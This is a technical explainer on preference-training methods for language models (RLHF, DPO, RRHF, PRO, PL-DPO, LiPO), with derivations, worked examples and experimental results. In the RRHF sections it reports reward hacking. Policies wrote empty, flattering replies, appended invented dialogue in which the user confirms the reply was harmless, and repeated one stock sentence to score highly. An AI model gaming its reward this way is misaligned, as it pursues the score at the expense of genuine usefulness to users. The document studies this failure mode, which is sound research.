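# Ranking, listwise and negative-feedback methods for aligning language models: how they work, what they cost and how well they perform

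## How preference training works and what RLHF requires

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people judge to be good. Before this, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage it only continues the text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. RLHF keeps several large models in memory at once, and it usually breaks human judgments down into comparisons between two answers. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many simpler replacements, some of which train directly on ranked lists of answers and others on answers that someone has marked as bad.

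Preference training is now only one part of the training that follows the text-prediction stage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes recipes from 2026 that also include reinforcement learning against verifiers (programs that check whether an answer is correct) and a final step that merges several specialist models into one.

### Answers as probabilities

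A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens t_1 to t_T:

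π(y | x) = π(t_1 | x) × π(t_2 | x, t_1) × … × π(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_(T−1))

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of an answer several hundred tokens long is too small to compute with reliably, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Each extra token makes the sum more negative, so a long answer tends to get a lower total than a short one of equal quality. Several later methods divide the total by the answer's length to correct for this.

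Researchers call the language model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is a complete answer. π_θ denotes the policy being trained, and θ denotes its adjustable weights.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good answers. SFT minimizes the loss −log π_θ(y | x), which raises the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This is the same loss as in the text-prediction stage, except that it covers only the answer's tokens. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

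SFT has no term that lowers the probability of bad answers. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, describe an experiment from the paper on ORPO, a method that merges SFT with preference training. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset also raised the probability of the rejected ones, plausibly because both kinds of answer are grammatical and often differ only slightly. SFT also needs good demonstrations, which are expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

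### The reward model

RLHF uses such judgments to train a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of any answer with a number r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. Their labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

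The link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one. Then

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training picks the reward model's weights so that the preferences people actually expressed become as probable as possible, which means minimising

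L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO below relies on this.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each of a prompt's K answers appeared in K−1 separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting and saved computation. But the loss was still an average over pairs, with every pair weighted equally. Confusing the best answer with the second best therefore adds as much to the loss as confusing the two worst, if the rewards are equally far off. Much of the work on ranked lists starts from this limitation.

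The reward model also predicts human preferences imperfectly. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgments were not used in training, the models predicted 69.6% of preferences correctly. A policy trained to maximize the reward model's score without constraint will produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

### The RLHF objective and PPO's four models

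For that reason the last step of RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts and over the answers that the current policy generates for them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model gives little probability. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring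 answers.

Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise this objective directly, because an answer is a string of discrete, randomly sampled tokens and there is no derivative through the sampling. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and each round involves four models.

The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each finished answer a single score. The reference model supplies its own probability for every token, which is used to compute the KL penalty. Because the reward comes only at the end of an answer that may contain hundreds of tokens, it doesn't show how much each token contributed. The value model (also called the critic) therefore predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come after penalties. The advantage is the reward received minus this prediction. PPO raises the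 probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, as does a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. Lambert says it is common to take one to four gradient steps per batch before the policy generates new answers.

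Training changes two of the four models, the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from the weights of the reward model. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. According to Wang and colleagues, RRHF, one of the earliest ranking methods, was a response to the amount of memory these four models take up. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later reinforcement learning algorithm, drops the value model and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

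Despite its complexity, RLHF produced a large improvement. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3. A simpler method is worth using only if it keeps most of that improvement.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes two of the four models. Removing the reward model is part of its appeal, because a poorly trained one can do great damage to the policy that learns from it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Most of the later ranking and negative-feedback methods borrow from DPO, so its derivation is worth following.

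It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the best possible policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The partition term, Z(x), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is the solution because the objective can be rewritten as a KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side, plus a term that the policy cannot affect, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

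The formula is useless as a recipe, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears on both sides and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that language models can compute. Replacing the unknown π_opt with the policy under training gives the DPO loss:

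L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than under the reference model and negative if less probable. The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model describing preferences accurately. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for the Plackett–Luce model, which covers whole rankings.

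To illustrate the loss, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred answer and −38 to the rejected one.

| State of the policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, identical to the reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer up, rejected answer down | −36 | −43 | 0.4 and −0.5 | 0.34 |
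| Both answers down | −44 | −51 | −0.4 and −1.3 | 0.34 |

At the start both implicit rewards are zero, so their difference is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.69. In the second row the difference is 0.9. Since σ(0.9) is 0.71, the loss falls to 0.34.

In the last row, the difference is again 0.9 and the loss is equally low, but the preferred answer is now about 55 times less probable than it was at the start. Lambert reports that DPO commonly lowers the probability of both answers, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability may shift to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. How much harm this does in practice is still unclear.

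Each gradient step on the loss adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. Each pair's contribution has a weight equal to σ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.29 in the other two rows, so a pair affects training less once the policy's implicit reward clearly favors the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. This risk is greater when training uses only bad answers.

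DPO needs no reward model, value model or newly generated answers during training. The reference model's probabilities can also be computed beforehand, since they never change for a fixed dataset. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### Where the later methods depart from this

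Each prompt x has K answers, y_1 to y_K. The policy gives answer i a score s_i, and a person or a reward model gives the answer a quality label ψ_i. Training adjusts the policy to make its scores agree with the labels. The methods differ in what they use as labels, how they compute scores and where the answers come from.

DPO usually compares two answers per prompt (K = 2). A listwise method uses the whole list of answers at once, so the loss for each answer depends on all the others. Labelers often rank several answers per prompt to get more out of each reading, so these lists may already exist.

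A ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. DPO therefore treats a pair of nearly equal answers the same way as a pair in which one answer is far better. Methods that use ψ_i as a number can give more weight to the larger difference, but they need numbers that reflect how good each answer is, and these usually come from a reward model. A method can thus avoid loading a reward model during training and still depend on one to prepare its data.

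People can also give feedback by rating single answers instead of comparing them, as when chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is designed for such unpaired ratings. Negative-only training uses only the bad answers. The difficulty is that probabilities add up to one, so making a bad answer less likely must make other outputs more likely, and the data don't determine which ones.

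A method can also drop the reference model. Methods that keep it usually score an answer with DPO's implicit reward, while the others use the answer's log-probability, often divided by its length. Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. RRHF, PRO and CPO all drop it and add an SFT term on the best answer, which restores some of the lost stability.

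Finally, the methods differ in where their training answers come from. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the current policy has just written. DPO is normally offline and trains on a dataset collected beforehand, often from other models. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning came out slightly ahead of DPO, and one proposed explanation is that offline answers differ from what the policy would write itself. The evidence is mixed. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, concluded that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the gap in quality between the answers matters more than which model wrote them.

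### The 2024 survey and its "negative" group

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce sorted the alignment methods of the time by thirteen properties. One of their groups concerns ranked lists, and another concerns negative feedback.

| Method | Group in the survey | Training data for each prompt | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO) | Listwise | List of answers with scores | Yes |
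| Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF) | Listwise | List of answers in order | No |
| Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) | Listwise | List in order, with score gaps from a reward model | No |
| Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) | Negative | Bad answer, set against the model's own samples | Yes |
| Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) | Negative | Bad answer alone | Yes |
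| Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) | Negative | Good and bad translation | No |

The three listwise methods all start from several answers to one prompt and train the policy to score them in ranked order. The negative-feedback methods have less in common, because "negative" covers three different tasks.

D2O, listed in the survey as *Negating Negatives*, lowers the probability of harmful answers and discards the human-preferred ones, on the grounds that preferred answers are often flawed too. CPO keeps a preferred answer in every training example and raises its probability, but takes that answer from a strong model when the model's translation is better than the human one. NPO is used for unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. Its "bad" answers are the material to forget and need not be bad in any other sense.

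Wang and colleagues justify the group on the single premise that language models now outperform people at tasks such as translation and summarization, so model output can serve as the good example. This premise fits CPO, but it has little to do with forgetting a text and is not the main reason for D2O. Liu and colleagues criticise the survey's categories more generally for overlapping.

The survey also contains some errors of detail. Its summary table lists CPO as using a reference model, although the survey explains elsewhere that CPO's loss does not need one. Two of the printed losses have wrong signs. Minimising the LiPO loss as printed would train the model to rank better answers below worse ones, and the SFT term in the printed CPO loss would make the preferred translation less probable. The original papers have the correct formulas.

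## RRHF and PRO: training a model to rank several answers

In 2023, two teams with members at Alibaba proposed training the policy directly on ranked lists of answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, mainly wanted to avoid running PPO's four models and tuning its many settings. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), who introduced PRO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, shared that aim and also objected to splitting rankings into pairs. Both methods score answers by the probabilities the policy assigns them, but their loss functions treat errors differently.

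### RRHF: a penalty for every pair in the wrong order

RRHF starts from K answers to one prompt. The answers can come from the policy itself, from another model or from a human writer. Each answer has a quality label ψ_i, and its score is its average log-probability per token:

s_i = log π_θ(y_i | x) / |y_i|

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. A score of −1.2 means that the policy gave the answer's tokens a probability of about 30% each, taking the geometric mean. The ranking loss then adds up a penalty over all pairs in which answer i is worse than answer j:

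L_rank = Σ max(0, s_i − s_j), over all pairs with ψ_i < ψ_j

This is a hinge loss, which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. The loss for a pair is zero if the worse answer has the lower score, as it should, and otherwise equals the difference between the two scores.

Suppose the policy scores four answers, ordered from best to worst, at −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order. The second answer outscores the first by 0.3, and the fourth outscores the first by 0.2 and the third by 0.5. The ranking loss is the sum of these gaps, 1.0.

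A correctly ordered pair has no penalty and produces no gradient. Every wrongly ordered pair produces a gradient of the same size with respect to its two scores, whether they are wrong by 0.01 or 0.5. The loss uses only the order of the labels, and each pair's contribution is independent of the other answers. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes RRHF as a pairwise objective on listwise data, although the Salesforce survey classifies it as listwise.

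Yuan and colleagues took the hinge loss from an earlier method for training summarization models. That method required the better answer to lead by a margin that grew with the distance between the two ranks. They dropped the margin because it took time to tune and the results were good without it. Without the margin, a pair stops contributing to the loss as soon as the two scores are level, so the policy may end up barely favoring the better answer. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper on this family of losses, notes that DPO's logistic loss, unlike a hinge, keeps increasing the difference between the preferred and rejected answers toward infinity when they can be cleanly separated.

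A policy could satisfy the ranking loss by making all four answers very improbable, as long as the order was right. RRHF therefore adds an SFT term on the best answer:

L_RRHF = L_rank − log π_θ(y_best | x)

The two terms have equal weight. In preliminary experiments, Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, and both did worse. In the printed formula, the SFT term is a sum over tokens, while the scores are averages over tokens, so code that averages the SFT term instead will balance the two losses differently. For a best answer of 100 tokens with a score of −1.2 and a ranking loss of 1.0, the SFT term would be 120 if summed and 1.2 if averaged.

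RRHF is still in use. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trains models with a variant that has an adjustable weight on the ranking loss and multiplies each pair's penalty by the sigmoid of the gap between the two quality labels. The sigmoid of a positive gap lies between 0.5 and 1, so a huge gap counts at most twice as much as a tiny one.

### Why RRHF needs neither a value model nor a reference model

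RRHF compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so it doesn't need a value model, which PPO uses to predict how much reward to expect. The reward model can score all the answers before training, so only the model being trained has to be in memory.

The case for dropping the reference model is weaker. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is unnecessary because the standard version of RRHF collects its answers beforehand, so the reward model never scores anything the updated policy writes. But DPO also trains on a fixed dataset and keeps its reference model. Nothing in RRHF's ranking loss limits how far the probabilities move, so in practice the SFT term has to keep the policy from drifting.

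Yuan and colleagues also let the policy write new answers during training, updating the sampling model every 32 steps. Without a KL penalty, the average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but the policy had learned to write friendly, empty replies that repeatedly thanked the user. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, rose from about 14 to 64. With a small KL penalty, the perplexity was about 20 and the reward was −0.86, still higher than any offline version reached, but this setup needs the reference model again.

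Perplexity doesn't always reveal the problem. In a smaller test, GPT-2 was trained to complete movie reviews positively, again with fresh samples and no penalty. It earned an almost perfect reward of 0.99 at normal perplexity by completing very different reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

### How RRHF performed

The main tests used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of dialogues in which people marked one of two replies as better. The starting model was usually Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each training list normally held six answers, four written by the starting model and the two from the dataset. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored them.

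| Source of the answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Dataset, preferred replies | −1.24 |
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca, SFT term of RRHF only | −1.14 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, best of four samples | −0.97 |

Diverse beam search looks for several probable but different answers, while top-p sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The PPO baseline also used top-p sampling. Three runs with diverse beam search gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, a spread smaller than the advantage of top-p sampling.

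The third row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method. With answers from ordinary beam search, full RRHF scored −1.03, and removing the ranking loss lowered the score to −1.14. Most of the improvement over Alpaca therefore came from the ranking.

One weakness of these rewards is that they came from the same reward model that labeled the training answers, so Yuan and colleagues also asked people to compare answers. RRHF won 27 comparisons with PPO, lost 25 and tied 48. A difference of two in a hundred shows only that the methods were about equal, especially as pairs of reviewers agreed just 58% of the time, though Yuan and colleagues interpreted it as RRHF outperforming PPO. RRHF clearly beat the dataset's preferred replies, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses.

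Models trained with RRHF earned average rewards close to those of the best answers in their training lists. With diverse beam search, the trained Alpaca averaged −1.02 and the best answers in its lists averaged −0.95. For LLaMA the figures were −1.34 and −1.27. When the lists contained only the two dataset replies, three starting models all averaged −1.31 after training, and the best replies averaged −1.28. So LLaMA did worse than Alpaca because it wrote worse samples to learn from, and the method can hardly improve a model beyond the best answers it is shown.

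RRHF is a way of learning from best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers for every question a user asks. RRHF generates n answers to each training question once, before training, and the trained model then writes a single answer to each new question.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to raise the achievable reward by sampling from the trained model and training again. The model's reward improved to −0.96 in the second round and −0.94 in the third, while that of the best samples improved much faster, to −0.77 and −0.65. However, the models had begun to add imaginary dialogue in which the user confirms that the reply was harmless and helpful. The evaluation cut this dialogue off. Without the cut, the model's reward stayed close to that of the best samples, which suggests that part of what it had learned from them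 was to add such dialogue.

RRHF also made the policy better at telling good answers from bad ones. Before training, Alpaca gave the preferred reply a higher average log-probability in only 45% of the dataset's pairs, which is worse than chance. After RRHF it did so in 62%, while the reward model that had supplied the training labels picked the preferred reply in 68%. SFT alone doesn't make a model reliable at this. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then compared the average log-probabilities they gave to correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The correct solution scored higher only about 70% of the time.

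### PRO: the best answer against all the rest

PRO keeps RRHF's score, the average log-probability per token, but replaces the separate pairs with contrasts between one answer and many. Number the answers from best to worst. The first contrast sets the best answer against the whole list:

exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

This fraction is close to one if the best answer has by far the highest score. PRO then removes the best answer, sets the second best against those that remain, and continues until one answer is left. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these fractions:

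L_rank = −Σ_k log [exp(s_k) / Σ_(j≥k) exp(s_j)], for k = 1 to K−1

The product is the probability of the ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a favorite from the list, then a favorite from what is left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Song and colleagues reached the formula by extending a pairwise contrast and noticed afterwards that it matched Plackett–Luce. According to *Follow the Winners* (2026), PRO's contribution is to use the language model itself as the ranker, whereas older learning-to-rank methods fit a separate scoring function.

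A list of K answers needs K−1 contrasts. For nine answers, that means 8 contrasts instead of 36 pairs.

Take the four scores from before: −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 0.301, 0.407, 0.223 and 0.368.

| Step | Remaining answers | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 0.301 / 1.299 = 0.232 |
| 2 | Second, third, worst | 0.407 / 0.998 = 0.408 |
| 3 | Third, worst | 0.223 / 0.591 = 0.378 |

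Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0357, so the loss is −log 0.0357, or about 3.33. If all four answers had equal scores, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 1/24, and the loss would be log 24, or about 3.18. The policy's scores are therefore slightly worse than equal scores, which amount to ranking the answers at random.

If the same four scores were in the right order, with −0.9 for the best answer and −1.5 for the worst, RRHF's ranking loss would be zero. The Plackett–Luce loss would still be 2.60, and training on it would keep widening the gaps.

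The two losses also differ in how they change the scores of individual answers. The next table gives the negative derivative of each loss with respect to each score, which shows how strongly and in which direction the loss moves that score.

| Answer | Score | RRHF's ranking loss | Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −1.2 | Up 2 | Up 0.77 |
| Second | −0.9 | Down 1 | Up 0.28 |
| Third | −1.5 | Up 1 | Up 0.23 |
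| Worst | −1.0 | Down 2 | Down 1.27 |

RRHF lowers the second answer's score because the model scores it above the best answer. The second answer's two other pairs are already in the right order, so they contribute nothing. Under Plackett–Luce, those two pairs still count and outweigh the misordered pair, so the second answer's score rises.

These objectives therefore differ in more than notation. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, reaches the same conclusion with an algebraic test that reduces each method to a standard form. RRHF, DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss (known as ListMLE in learning to rank) have three different forms. Strictly, the test applies only to loss functions that never go flat, which excludes RRHF's hinge loss, but the table above shows the difference without it.

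### What keeps PRO from degrading the model

The upward and downward movements cancel out in both columns of that table. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither loss, so neither loss prevents the whole list from becoming less probable. PRO's first protection against this is the same as RRHF's, an SFT term on the best answer. PRO weights this term by 0.05 × (K−1)², where K is the length of the list, which gives 0.05 for pairs, 0.2 for lists of three and 0.8 for lists of five.

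The second protection deals with answers of nearly equal quality. Plain Plackett–Luce training pushes down everything below the current best answer, even an answer that is almost as good. When a reward model has supplied numerical labels, PRO divides each score by a temperature that depends on the gap in quality. At step k, the temperature for a worse answer i is

T_(k,i) = 1 / (ψ_k − ψ_i)

The answer that should rank first at each step gets the smallest of its competitors' temperatures. Dividing by the temperature is the same as multiplying by the score gap, so a near-tie has little effect.

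Suppose the reward model rates the four answers 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.0. In the first step without temperatures, the downward push is 0.31 on the second answer and 0.28 on the worst. With temperatures, these fall to 0.07 and 0.20, while the upward push on the best answer grows from 0.77 to 1.87. The upward and downward pushes no longer cancel, and the net effect is to raise the scores. The loss is also no longer a true Plackett–Luce likelihood, because an answer's effective score changes from step to step.

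Song and colleagues removed the two protections separately and together. The table gives the average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, for lists of three answers in which either Alpaca or ChatGPT wrote the third.

| Version of PRO | Alpaca lists | ChatGPT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| Without the SFT term | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| Without temperatures | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| Without either | 32.33 | 43.16 |

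Removing one protection, either the temperatures or the SFT term, barely changes the reward, and in two of the four cases the reward goes up. Removing both does far more damage. On the Alpaca lists, the model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, falls from 22 to 2, compared with 18 when only the SFT term is removed. Song and colleagues suggest that the temperatures keep training from penalizing neutral answers too heavily, and that the SFT term has a similar effect because it gives the best answer more weight. This fits the arithmetic above, in which each protection adds a net upward push that the ranking loss alone lacks.

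Wang, Li and colleagues turn this into a general criticism of RRHF, PRO and DPO. They argue that the "bad" answers in these lists often come from a competent model and are mostly sensible text, so lowering their probability without limit damages the model being trained. Their own loss raises a bad answer's score again once it has fallen a set distance below the lowest-scoring better answer. The criticism applies less to RRHF than to PRO and DPO, because RRHF's hinge loss is zero for any pair already in the right order.

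### PRO's results with two and three answers

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 160,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. For the longer lists, they added an answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT and ranked each list with a reward model. They scored the trained policies with a second reward model, which makes these figures more trustworthy than RRHF's.

| Method | Original pairs | Third answer from Alpaca | Third answer from ChatGPT |
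|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

Song and colleagues write that PRO consistently gets higher reward scores than all the fine-tuned baselines, but in their table DPO scored higher with Alpaca's additions, at 59.27 to PRO's 58.72.

PRO's 2.6-point lead over DPO on the original pairs is also hard to credit to ranking. With only two answers, the Plackett–Luce loss is the ordinary pairwise logistic loss, so the lead must come from something else, such as the different score, the SFT term, the temperatures or the tuning. The lead also varied by test. PRO scored 62.96 on harmlessness against DPO's 54.43, but DPO led 50.13 to 48.51 on one of the three helpfulness tests.

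In the columns with three answers, the source of the extra answer matters more than the choice between most of the methods. Plain SFT on the best answer gains 6 points when ChatGPT rather than Alpaca writes the extra answer. The ablations also show a smaller effect from changing the method. When PRO kept only its first contrast, the best answer against the other two, it ignored the order of the two losing answers, and the reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists.

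Song and colleagues then tested lists of up to five answers and found that longer lists generally gave better results. After the first added answer, more answers from Alpaca helped little, while more from ChatGPT kept helping. Variety also seemed to matter, since in lists of four, adding one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. These experiments don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer list is also more likely to contain an excellent answer for the SFT term to imitate, and the weight of that term rises sixteenfold from lists of two to lists of five. Separating these effects requires comparing losses on identical lists, which *LiPO* later did.

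Adding the policy's own answers to the lists during training lowered the reward by about one point on the original pairs and on the Alpaca lists, but raised it by 0.4 on the ChatGPT lists. The simplest version of this method quickly overfitted the reward model, as RRHF had with fresh samples.

To check the reward models, Song and colleagues compared replies from a model trained with PRO on the original pairs with the dataset's preferred replies. GPT-4 chose PRO in 55% of cases and the dataset's reply in 41%. Human annotators chose PRO in 22.5% and the dataset's reply in 21.25%, and called the rest ties. Song and colleagues say that both kinds of judge significantly favored PRO, but the human annotators chose the two about equally often.

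### PL-DPO: the same likelihood with a reference model

The DPO paper contains a Plackett–Luce version of its loss, now often called PL-DPO. It has the same form as PRO's ranking loss but uses DPO's implicit reward as the score:

L_PL-DPO = −Σ_k log [exp(s_k) / Σ_(j≥k) exp(s_j)], with s_i = β log(π_θ(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x))

The derivation follows the one for pairs. In the Plackett–Luce formula, the term β log Z(x) multiplies every exponential by the same factor, Z(x)^β, which cancels from the numerator and denominator of each fraction. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this happens at every step of the ranking, so the derivation works for lists of any length. Rafailov and colleagues ran no experiments with this version, but others have since used it. For example, *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses it to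 train models on ranked chains of video captions.

PRO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy, while PL-DPO uses the change in the whole answer's log-probability since training began, with no division by length. At the start every implicit reward in PL-DPO is zero, so its loss for any four answers is 3.18. PRO's starting loss depends on the probabilities the initial model gives the answers, and in the example it is 3.33. If a good answer uses unusual words and a bad one is full of common phrases, PRO has to make the good answer more probable per token than the bad one, whereas PL-DPO only has to raise the good answer's probability relative to its own starting point.

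A score without a reference model can also be derived from an objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the penalty for moving away from a reference model with a bonus for keeping the policy's probability spread out. The reward then equals α log π(y | x), where α sets the strength of the bonus, plus a term that cancels as before. The resulting Plackett–Luce loss is close to PRO's, but PRO's temperatures and SFT term have no such justification.

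Liu, Qin and colleagues state that the Plackett–Luce loss in their framework is equivalent to both PL-DPO and PRO. Their proof substitutes the implicit reward for the score, which gives Rafailov and colleagues' formula. This shows the equivalence to PL-DPO, but the equivalence to PRO holds only if PRO's scores are replaced by implicit rewards and its SFT term and temperatures are removed.

Liu, Qin and colleagues report PL-DPO and PRO in a single row of their experimental results. The model behind that row used implicit rewards, so its results are evidence about PL-DPO but only weak evidence about PRO as Song and colleagues published it. Liu, Qin and colleagues also criticize both methods for ignoring how far apart the answers are in quality. That is true of PL-DPO and of PRO's basic loss, but PRO's temperatures use this information.

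## LiPO: weighting pairs by their effect on the whole ranking

Long before PRO, search engineers studied how to use differences in quality when ranking documents, in a branch of machine learning called learning to rank. In *LiPO* (short for Listwise Preference Optimization), Liu and colleagues at Google applied that work to language models. They showed that several alignment methods match known ranking losses, and proposed a new method, LiPO-λ, which still compares answers in pairs but weights each pair by its effect on the whole ranking.

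### From search results to answers

A search engine's ranking model takes a query and gives each candidate document a relevance score. In LiPO, the prompt is the query, the K answers are the documents and the score s_i is DPO's implicit reward, as in PL-DPO. Each answer also has a quality label ψ_i between 0 and 1. Any ranking loss can therefore train a language model.

| Alignment method | Ranking loss | Origin | Loss for one prompt |
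|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | Pairwise hinge | RankSVM, 2002 | Σ max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)) |
| DPO on all pairs | Pairwise logistic | RankNet, 2005 | Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) |
| PL-DPO | ListMLE | 2008 | −log of the Plackett–Luce probability |

The sums run over all pairs in which answer i has the higher label. With two answers, the logistic loss is exactly the DPO loss, because log(1 + e^(−z)) equals −log σ(z). SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), a 2023 method, uses a hinge loss as RRHF does, but with a margin, so a pair stops contributing only once the better answer leads by 1. The hinge loss here matches a later version of SLiC, which measures scores against a reference model and has no regularization term.

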